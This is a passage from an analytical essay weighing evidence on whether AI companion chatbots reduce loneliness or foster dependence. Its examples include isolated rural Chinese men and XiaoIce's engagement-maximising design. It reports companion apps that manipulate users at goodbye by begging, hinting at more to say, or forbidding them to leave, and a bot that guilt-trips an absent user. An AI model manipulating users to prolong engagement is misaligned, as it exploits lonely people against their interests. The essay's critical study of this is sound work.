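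The trials behind these null results could all have missed small effects. If Guingrich and Graziano split their participants evenly, each group had about 90 people, and a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) or more. A difference of 0.4 would move an average person past roughly a sixth of the population. Li's groups were about as small. Fang and colleagues could have detected differences of about 0.2 standard deviations between voice and text. Adjusting for people's starting scores would let the trials detect somewhat smaller differences, but they could still have missed small effects.

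An average near zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's support may comfort a lonely student but also make talking with real people feel more uncomfortable, because the chatbot demands so little. The comfort would appear within days, while the discomfort might take months to develop.

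There is also experimental evidence that a chatbot can lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. However, everyone in the study had somebody they needed to talk to, and the AI provided practice more than company.

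### A year of loneliness surveys

Dunn also worked on the broadest long-term study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 completed all four and another 466 completed three. In each survey, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

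Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next. People who increased their chatbot use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Because one measurement came before the other, this is better evidence about cause than a single survey. Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, moves and other upheavals. These did not lead to more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

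But chatbot use predicted greater isolation on only one of two measures, a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. Dunn argues in Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure captures something close to a stable self-image, which a chatbot wouldn't be expected to change in a few months. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the first result were a fluke, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Folk told 404 Media not to call the relationship a spiral, since something else in people's lives might be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

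*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched companion users with similar people and compared how each group's language changed over time. Users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can account only for differences the researchers know about. For example, a person who starts using a companion the week his wife leaves might look just like his match in every earlier post.

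Both studies examined how people felt or what they expressed, and neither counted how often participants saw anyone. They are therefore evidence about loneliness, but they don't show whether companions affect isolation.

### Time spent with other people

Some users pick a chatbot over a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person. This replaced at least one conversation with a person, though some of the teenagers might otherwise have kept the matter to themselves.

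A study by Zhang and colleagues at Stanford comes closest to measuring whether companions displace human contact over a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They measured how far chatbots had become part of users' daily lives (which they call intensity), whether users turned to them for companionship, and how much users confided in them. At the follow-up they also asked how much time participants spent with other people in person.

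Heavier users spent less time with people. A participant whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average had about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. If 100 people were ranked from least to most in-person time, that difference would put an otherwise average person at about 43rd instead of 50th. The figures for companionship use and for confiding were similar, at 0.14 and 0.15.

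The effect on well-being through reduced contact was far smaller, because it is the product of two modest associations. Heavier use went with 0.17 units less contact, and each unit of contact went with about 0.14 more well-being. The resulting drop in well-being is about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. It is statistically distinguishable from zero but too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

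Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. Their coefficients don't really support this. For intensity of use, reduced in-person contact accounted for about −0.02 and the other −0.06 remained, so contact explains roughly a quarter of the total. The conclusion seems to rest on the remaining −0.06 not being statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the true value is zero.

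A more basic problem is that the measurements of chatbot use, human contact and well-being all come from the same survey. Imagine a user who chats with a Character.AI persona now and then. In the eighth month, her closest friend moves to another state. By the twelfth month she sees fewer people, feels worse and spends her evenings with the persona. The follow-up survey would record heavy use, little contact and low well-being, just as it would if using the chatbot had caused her to see fewer people. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for participants' chatbot use and well-being a year earlier, but that doesn't help here because the changes all happened between the two surveys. They could not adjust for earlier contact because the first survey did not measure it.

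How heavily people used the chatbot at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later. Every link to lower well-being involved how much they were using it at the follow-up. This could mean that only sustained use does harm, but it fits equally well with people talking to chatbots more when they are unhappy.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots on the platform. The displacement hypothesis predicts that their time with other people would have recovered, but checking this would have required measuring contact both times. Compared with those who did not return, the people who returned had started out with lower well-being and less intense use, and were more often single. The researchers applied a statistical correction for these differences, but such a correction can account only for differences captured in the data.

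So displacement probably happens to some extent, but the best study can't show how much of the 0.17 it accounts for. If heavy use caused all of it, companions would be modestly reducing their heavier users' contact with other people.

### Whether people with few friends fare worst

In August 2026, several outlets reported that companions do most harm to people who have few others to talk to. Stanford University (2026) summarised the research as showing that users with limited offline networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) singled out the same group. These reports were based on an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. Participants reported their well-being only once, so the survey cannot show whether they became lonelier after seeking support.

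In the survey, well-being was lower among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship than among other users, and lower among people with small networks than among those with large ones. In the model that includes both factors, companionship use went with a score 0.22 lower, and a network one standard deviation smaller than average went with a score about 0.49 lower. A companionship user with a network that small therefore scored about 0.7 below an otherwise similar person with an average network who used the chatbot for something else. Such users are the worst off, but this doesn't show that the companion hurts them most, because the 0.22 difference could be the same for everybody.

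To find out, researchers have to test whether the gap between companionship users and others is wider among people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their preprint and found no evidence of a wider gap. The coefficient was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.51, so a difference at least that large would turn up about half the time by chance alone. They also compared how well the data were predicted by a model in which the gap varied with network size and a simpler one in which it did not. The data favoured the simpler model by about 6.5 to 1.

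The result leaves some room for doubt because the confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.28. If the true value were at the top of that range, companionship use would be associated with a drop of about 0.50 for people whose networks were one standard deviation below average, and with no drop for people one standard deviation above it. The researchers also tested whether the effect was negligible, and the result supported that conclusion, but an interval this wide makes it hard to rule out a moderate difference.

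The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with slightly different data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that 244 people donated their chat transcripts, compared with 237 in the preprint. Its account of the published version mentions no test showing that companionship use harms isolated people more than others, but it does say that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. The preprint's coefficients suggest something quite different. The table shows the well-being they predict relative to an average user, where "light" and "heavy" use, and "small" and "large" networks, mean one standard deviation below and above the mean.

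| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Heavy users were better off than light users in both rows, and the gap was larger among people with small networks (0.72 against 0.28). Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a large network made less difference among heavy users, and suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. Someone sympathetic to companions could say instead that heavy use partly makes up for having few friends. The numbers fit both readings, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. The study's measure of intensity also includes taking pride in using chatbots and talking to many of them, so a high score may partly reflect enthusiasm for a hobby.

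People's reasons for using the chatbot seem to matter more than how much they use it. Heavier use went with higher well-being among people who came mainly for something other than companionship, but was almost unrelated to well-being among those who came mainly for companionship. In that second group, more confiding went with lower well-being. These differences between the groups disappeared when the researchers classified users by how they described the relationship. The conversations in which people confided most were often about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%), so many heavy confiders were probably already in distress.

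*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults that also goes against the news reports. In that study, companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

None of this supports the compensation hypothesis. If companionship from a chatbot made up for missing friends, its users would have suffered less from having small social networks, and they didn't. In the Stanford data, an isolated man who uses a companion for company is neither especially harmed nor especially helped by it.

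### Whether companions widen social inequality

Even if companions affect every user the same way, they might still widen the gap between people with many ties and people with few. Stanford HAI describes a vicious circle in which people with small social networks are drawn to use companions intensely, which reduces their contact with others and makes them lonelier. People with plenty of friends would use chatbots for work or entertainment and lose little.

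The argument holds only if people with fewer social ties use companions more, and they do, but only slightly. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with networks one standard deviation smaller were about 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, from a base of about 12%. In the chat transcripts, network size made no difference to how much of the conversation was for companionship, though people with small networks said they confided more.

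The argument also assumes that companionship use causes harm. Suppose the whole coefficient of −0.22 is causal. If 3 more people in every 100 with small networks become companionship users, and each loses 0.22, the average well-being of people with small networks falls by less than 0.01. The existing gap between those groups is about 0.49, so this would widen it by between 1% and 2%. That is too little to support the claim that companions are a major cause of inequality in friendship. However, the calculation covers only people who already use Character.AI, and the gap could grow more if isolated people are much likelier to start using such apps.

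For the cycle to continue, use would have to lead to more use. The year-long study provides some support for this, since people who began with more intense use later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. But people tend to keep up habits for many reasons, so persistence alone does not show that the chatbot draws them in further.

A different version of the argument seems more troubling for isolated people. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with a companion, the friend who would have spent it with them loses out too. A man with only two friends would lose half his company if one stopped calling, even if he had never used a chatbot himself, while a woman with twenty would barely notice. In a village where the remaining bachelors rely mostly on each other for company, a popular companion could leave even the non-users more alone. Nobody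 seems to have measured this. It would take data on whole groups of friends, and the studies so far have recruited unconnected individuals online.

Companions might also narrow the gap, and the Japanese finding and the overall results for heavy users with small networks both hint at this. People who already have someone to call at midnight gain little from a companion that answers then. Current data support the claim that isolated people turn to companions slightly more often, but only weakly support the claim that they are worse off for it.

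### Differences between groups of users

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, non-binary users were about 18 percentage points more likely than women to name companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots, although they used them less intensely overall. The researchers suggest that people in marginalised groups may look to chatbots for connection when offline support is limited. The 18-point gap was the largest difference between groups in the survey, but it appeared only in the question about main purpose. Non-binary users were no more likely to describe their chatbot as a friend or partner, and their transcripts contained no more companionship than other users' did.

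Non-binary participants in the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues were also more likely than women to stop using chatbots. Their odds of still using them at the follow-up were about a third of women's. Only about 38 of those who returned were non-binary, so the exact figure means little, but they don't appear to have been growing dependent on chatbots.

Single people used Character.AI less intensely than people with partners and were slightly less likely to use it mainly for companionship. They also had clearly lower well-being, by 0.34 or more in most of the models, whether or not they used the chatbot for companionship. Being single at the start made no significant difference to how people used chatbots a year later. Men and women hardly differed in the first survey, but men reported somewhat more companionship use in the follow-up.

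These are differences in who uses companions and how. The models do not test whether companionship use is better or worse for single or non-binary people than for others, so a provider couldn't use them to decide whom to warn.

Personality and circumstances may explain more than demographic labels do. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. How long they chatted did not directly predict how lonely they were. A model with neuroticism, network size and problematic use accounted for about half the variation in loneliness. The result for problematic use is less informative than it sounds, because questionnaires measure it partly by whether people use the technology to escape low moods or prefer it to company.

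Liu and colleagues sorted their participants into seven types. Two of these, "fulfilled dependent" and "socially challenged frequent", involve heavy reliance on chatbots, but their names suggest that it can have very different results. Some users gained social confidence, and others risked becoming more isolated. The types come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the chatbot caused either outcome.

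People with the strongest bonds to an AI do not seem to be much less lonely than other users. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey data from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes. They found five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the relationship, but loneliness barely varied across the profiles. Users can feel cared for and still lack human company, which may help explain why they often say a companion has done them good while researchers struggle to find an effect.

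### How far the evidence reaches marriage-excluded men

The people in these studies live very differently from the bachelors of Guizhou. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 59% of the original participants had a partner and the median age was 27. All were English speakers living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the study excludes anyone who tried it and gave up in the first week. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, about a quarter of participants were married and more than half had a college degree, whereas more than half of the never-married men Zhou and Hesketh surveyed had not gone beyond primary school.

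Even the single Americans are a poor proxy for marriage-excluded men. Most of them can hope to meet someone, and few have relatives who regard a single man of 35 as a failure. The Stanford models also group single people who are content with those who are desperate to marry, so the coefficient for "single" is an average over both. It provides little evidence about men who are single against their will in a place where nearly everyone else their age has a family.

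The finding that users feel relief after a session should apply to a farmer in Guizhou better than some other findings do. That relief probably depends on feeling heard, and there is no obvious reason he would need that less than an American does. If anything, he has fewer other ways to get it. But the companion would have to understand his dialect and his life, and he would have to be comfortable confiding in a phone.

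The estimates of displacement should generalize least well to isolated bachelors, because they come mostly from people with plenty of company to lose. The average loss in hours might well be smaller among these bachelors than in the American data, but one who stops going to the only card game he is invited to may not be asked again.

Li's comparison with a fellow student also has different implications in a village, because it shows only that a peer is better than a chatbot when both are available. The farmer would have reason to text another bachelor if there were one he could bring himself to write to, but if there weren't, the finding wouldn't be a reason to give up the companion. Dunn takes much the same view in Association for Psychological Science, comparing chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating when you are very hungry and have nothing better in the house. She also says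 that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

Research in China has begun to examine whether human ties affect the link between companion use and loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, using the same short loneliness and network scales as many Western studies. But the participants were older volunteers in one of the country's largest cities, not a random sample, and were surveyed only once. Their loneliness may have more to do with grown-up children and widowhood than with never having married.

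Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give a randomly chosen half of a group of unmarried village men free access to a companion, and give the other half something equally welcome, such as a phone plan. They would measure loneliness, network size and hours with other people before the trial and every few months for a year. They would need about 800 men to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and Zhou and Hesketh found 957 in 48 villages.

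## Dependence and designs that foster it

A trial like that could show whether a companion makes village bachelors less lonely over a year. Some of the men would probably come to depend on it, and the provider would still have to decide whether to discourage, accept or encourage that dependence.

Serious distress at cutting back or the wearing away of alternatives is enough by itself to meet the definition of dependence. A man who would be seriously distressed if his companion closed tomorrow depends on it, even if he still sees all his friends. So does a man who would get over the closure in a week but has let his friendships lapse because he had the companion to talk to.

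### Reliance, habit, attachment and addiction

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as how much people turn to an AI for emotional support, and doesn't consider it a problem in itself. The paper reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

A habit can be weaker still. If the farmer opens the app after supper because he always does, a broken phone might only leave him restless for a few evenings. Some of what looks like devotion may be habit. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users' bonds with chatbots were based more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

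In psychology, people are attached to someone when they want to stay close to that person, turn to them in distress, draw on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Addiction means losing control over an activity, letting it crowd out the rest of life, and continuing despite the harm.

In a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues applied these stricter meanings to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with such systems, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). There is also no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots (*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*).

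The review is weak evidence that such attachment doesn't exist. The records of the original search had not survived, the reviewers do not present their 12 studies as exhaustive, and two of the 12 were preprints. De Freitas takes nearly the opposite view. Harvard's summary of his work calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, affirm users steadily and carry little risk of rejection. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as attachment, since De Freitas accepts that people can be attached even to celebrities and objects. On either view, the farmer could be dependent on his companion. If he turns to it whenever he is upset and would be miserable without it, he depends on it, whether or not it gives him any confidence to explore the world.

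Estimates of dependence are higher when the definition is looser. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire. Nguyen and colleagues looked for specific behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm in 10.5% (12 conversations). The true rate of harm could be higher, because a transcript shows only what the user mentions.

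Heavy use is also a poor guide to dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. They defined problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. People's earlier motives predicted problematic use, and using AI to manage feelings explained more of that link than frequent use did. Loneliness did not reliably predict it. However, the questionnaire counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so part of the link with managing feelings comes from overlap between the measures.

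### A hearing aid, a spouse and a phone call

A woman who has worn a hearing aid for ten years could not give it up without serious distress, so by the definition above she depends on it. This dependence does not need a cure. The hearing aid lets her follow the conversation at her daughter's table, which gives her more people to turn to. She also owns it, so it will keep working if the maker goes bankrupt, and she can buy another brand when it wears out.

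A happily married man depends on his wife, since losing her would devastate him. The marriage may expand or shrink the rest of his social life. In a village where adults socialize through their in-laws, it probably gives him more people to spend time with, but a jealous wife who quarrels with his friends until they stop calling leaves him with fewer. His wife could leave him, but she has a stake in the marriage too, and no company can change her personality overnight.

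A man who rings his sister for ten minutes every evening would miss the calls if she went on holiday, but he would manage. He relies on her, partly out of habit. If she were the only person who ever spoke to him, the same calls could amount to dependence.

A companion could resemble any of these. It might work like the hearing aid if a shy man practises with it before talking to his neighbours, or like the jealous wife if it disparages them to him. Dependence isn't always bad, but it seems to be when it drives other people out of someone's life, or when whoever controls the supply can exploit it or cut it off.

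### What XiaoIce's designers optimised

XiaoIce's designers fostered dependence, apparently without meaning any harm. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), they wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with the chatbot. They measured success by the number of active users and by expected conversation-turns per session (CPS), where a turn is roughly one exchange of messages. They reported an average of 23 turns for XiaoIce, which they said was higher than for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans.

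The word "expected" refers to a long-run average, which the designers estimated from millions of users, typically over one to six months. Averaging over months discourages tricks that only lengthen a single session. A bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can prolong one session, but few people will want to talk to it again. Helping someone book a concert ticket shortens the session, but the designers expected the resulting trust to raise the average over time.

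The designers modelled a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. At each turn, the program observes the state of the conversation and selects a skill, such as casual chat or recommending music, which then selects a reply. The user's response provides a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. The best policy, or rule for choosing, produces the highest expected CPS. The designers looked for it by trial and error, keeping what already held users' interest and trying new topics that might engage them more deeply.

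Suppose the user has the same probability, q, of leaving after every turn. The average session then lasts 1/q turns, so an average of 23 turns means he has about a 4.3% chance of leaving after each one. Halving that chance doubles the average to 46. Any reply that makes the user slightly less likely to leave will therefore raise the score, whether he stays because he is enjoying himself or because he feels guilty about going.

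When the farmer messages late at night about his old classmates, XiaoIce could ask more about them or suggest that he sleep so he can help his cousin in the morning. If asking leads to another 20 turns on average and suggesting sleep leads to 2, asking scores higher on engagement. The morning on the cousin's roof adds to the score only if it gives him more to say to XiaoIce later. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for citing XiaoIce as an example of a misaligned objective. Its designers optimised engagement, which can differ from what is good for the user.

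XiaoIce's designers showcased a user who began by testing its functions. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later he preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. The designers saw an emotional connection forming, though someone worried about him might have called it dependence. In the last session, the user said a woman had just turned him down, and XiaoIce encouraged him to try again with people by telling him there would always be a next time, although the metric did not specifically reward this.

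### XiaoIce's users

By the company's account, the men XiaoIce reached resembled the bachelors of Guizhou much more than the Americans in the loneliness studies do. In Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* (2020), XiaoIce's chief executive, Li Di, said that 75% of its Chinese users were male and that most came from "sinking markets", meaning small towns and villages less developed than the cities.

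One of them, whom the article calls Ming Xuan, lived in a village in Hebei and walked with a cane because of muscular atrophy in one leg. A woman he had met online came to visit and was shocked to discover his disability, and the relationship ended bitterly. When he later told XiaoIce that he was about to kill himself, it replied that it would always be there. He went back to bed, and two years later he credited XiaoIce with saving his life.

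Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, started messaging XiaoIce at 16 and talked to it night after night. He called it his first love and the only one who made him feel cared for. Once, when he had not talked to it as usual, XiaoIce messaged him to say it was very worried and asked him to write when he was free.

Both young men probably depended on XiaoIce, in that losing it would have caused them serious distress. It is less clear that they had lost any relationships because of it. Ming still hoped to meet somebody. He lifted weights, read books on how to charm women, and had gained some sexual confidence from his chats with the bot. A third user, in Jiangxi, reported having nobody else to talk to. But these three were devoted fans, and people who had stopped using XiaoIce, or had drifted away from their friends because of it, might have told different stories.

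Li said the company's new customisable partners were only meant as a "rebound", to support people who were still looking for a human partner. If they served that purpose, the company would lose users. A man who found a girlfriend and stopped using XiaoIce would lower its count of active users, and if his sessions got shorter as he recovered, he would also lower its CPS. In a village with hardly any unmarried women, a man might never find a partner and could keep using the companion for the rest of his life.

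Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as an independent company in July 2020, and it raised hundreds of millions of yuan that November. In 2025 Knox and colleagues still listed it among the platforms with millions of active users, but their source appears to date from 2021. It is unclear how many people talk to XiaoIce now, or whether Ming and Liu still do.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

A provider that wants longer sessions has an obvious opportunity to intervene when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited how six popular apps responded at that moment. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

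Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The audit doesn't show that staff at the other companies wrote or requested these replies. On Character.AI, for instance, users create the characters. But Flourish's result shows that a provider can avoid manipulative replies.

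The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a scripted goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to give up the app.

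| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
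| Begs, and claims to exist only for the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(Some replies in the audit seem to have used more than one tactic, because the shares add up to more than 100%. A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2%.)

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies to users who said they wanted to leave increased engagement by up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages sent after a hint at something left to say. Time spent rose about sixfold, to a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Three-quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

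A companion that begs or threatens could lose its provider customers, since both tactics made people much more inclined to quit. The hint was the most effective tactic and did not put people off at all, so a company that removed only the tactics its customers disliked would keep it.

Talking for an extra minute to Jessie, a companion the user has only just met, does not amount to dependence. Guilt had no effect in the experiment, possibly because, as the researchers suggested, participants had known Jessie so briefly. It might have more effect on a man who has confided in the same companion for a year. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" their companion by deleting it or leaving it idle.

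Heavy users probably encounter these tactics most. In three sets of chat data, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones. If the audit's average rate applied to those goodbyes, about one long conversation in five would end with an attempt to prolong it.

### Memory, first messages and paid intimacy

A companion that remembers last month's conversations saves its user from explaining himself again. It also makes leaving harder, because he would have to start over with a new app. Shi and colleagues argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to cap how much a system carries over between emotionally supportive conversations.

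In the four-week ChatGPT trial, among people who had daily five-minute conversations about personal matters, the preference for discussing such matters with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those who discussed impersonal topics. The shift is a worrying sign, but the trial detected no effect on loneliness or time spent with people. The trial also did not vary memory, so it can't show how much memory matters.

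A cap on memory would have a drawback for isolated users, who may have nobody else who remembers what they say. The farmer would have to tell his companion about his mother's operation again every week. Letting users copy their history to another service would make leaving easier without limiting what the companion remembers.

Messages that the companion sends first bring back users who might otherwise have spent the evening differently. These messages can be kind. According to Li, XiaoIce sent supportive messages for days to people who had just had a breakup. But the message to Liu came because he had stayed away, and its claim to be worried made his absence seem like something he had done to XiaoIce. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that bots that act needy can make users feel obliged to look after them, and that rewards for frequent use, such as unlockable abilities,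 add to the risk of dependence. It cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

Charging for intimacy could deepen dependence, because users who try to cut back would lose some of the companion's affection. Suppose the farmer pays a monthly fee for voice calls and a romantic mode. After a bad harvest he stops paying, and the companion, which used to call him darling, becomes merely friendly. He might well give up something else so that he can pay again. All the apps in the goodbye audit except Flourish sold premium add-ons, so their providers had a motive to charge for affection. There seems to be little direct evidence, though, that paying makes anyone more dependent. Such evidence would be hard to get from surveys, because people who are already attached are more likely to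 pay.

### When a companion changes or closes

In February 2023 Replika's provider, Luka, abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About a fifth of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

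*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' reactions after Replika changed with withdrawal from an addiction, though not a clinically diagnosable one. But people also feel grief and anger when they lose someone they love, so these reactions can't show that users were addicted. They are good evidence of dependence, because many users were seriously distressed when they lost something they relied on.

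*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of such events, compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a provider altered or ended people's companions. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them, money or company strategy for 11, and technical development for 5 (one case had two reasons). In 20 cases, the provider gave users no adequate warning. In 22, it offered them no help with the change, such as a way to save their conversations.

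For 19 of the events, the researchers tracked 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after, with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for unrelated changes in mood. Right after an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thinking before, this increase would bring the share to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

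The kind of disruption mattered more. When a provider removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more than in other disruptions. When the provider offered no help with the transition, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose about 49% more. Stress tended to ease over the following days.

These results probably overstate what a typical update does. The researchers included only events that users were known to have reacted badly to, except when a companion had disappeared altogether. The software labelled posts by their word patterns, so it may have counted some furious posts about a company "killing" a companion as suicidal. The people posting were also enthusiasts. But an isolated farmer who never posts might suffer more, because he has no forum of fellow users to grieve with.

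A closure can hurt users even when they are warned. The app Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it shut down. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 Soulmate users in which people often described the loss as a death and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Disruptions can also end a dependence. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* lists a study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches damaged trust and led people to give up the relationship.

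### Whether a companion is better than nothing

The best case for allowing dependence is that isolated people have few alternatives. Most of the older bachelors in the Guizhou villages will never find a wife nearby, with or without an app. A companion answers every night, doesn't reject a man for a bad leg or a poor household, and provides relief that seems real while it lasts. In a survey of student Replika users that Dolan cites, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. If a provider took the companion away from one of these bachelors to protect him from dependence, he would spend his evenings alone.

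Human bonds involve dependence too, and we don't usually treat it as a problem in a happy marriage. Most people would think their lives poorer without someone they could hardly bear to lose. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. It would be strange to accept that other people depend on their families but deny the loneliest people the only dependence available to them. When Sixth Tone asked Liu about XiaoIce's privacy risks, he said such problems meant nothing to lonely people like him and happy people could solve them.

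I find this argument persuasive against a ban, but "better than nothing" is a low standard for a design.

Knox and colleagues hold that a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose the farmer's loneliness averages 8 with no companion, 6 with one that begs him to stay up, and 5 with one that says goodnight. The companion that begs makes him less lonely than having none, but by this definition it still harms him because the provider could have built the one that says goodnight.

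A provider might argue that a kinder companion would not pay for itself, so users must choose between one that begs them to stay and none. This is doubtful for the crudest tactics, which make people want to quit, but more plausible for hinting that there is something left to say, which keeps people talking without annoying them. Even then, the farmer may want another hour of conversation tonight and also want to be someone who gets to bed on time. Knox and colleagues compare serving only the immediate wish to giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to stop.

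The comparison with marriage also leaves out the provider's power. A wife who leaves hurts one husband and usually loses something herself, whereas a company can change every user's companion in one update. After other platforms removed XiaoIce, the company filtered what it could say, which made it "dumber". One user asked Sixth Tone to tell Li, "You made money from us. Please don't take her away." A companion that ran on the farmer's own phone, with a memory he could copy, would be much closer to a hearing aid. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, set a partial precedent when it wound down its service and released a version meant to preserve the robot's basic functions.

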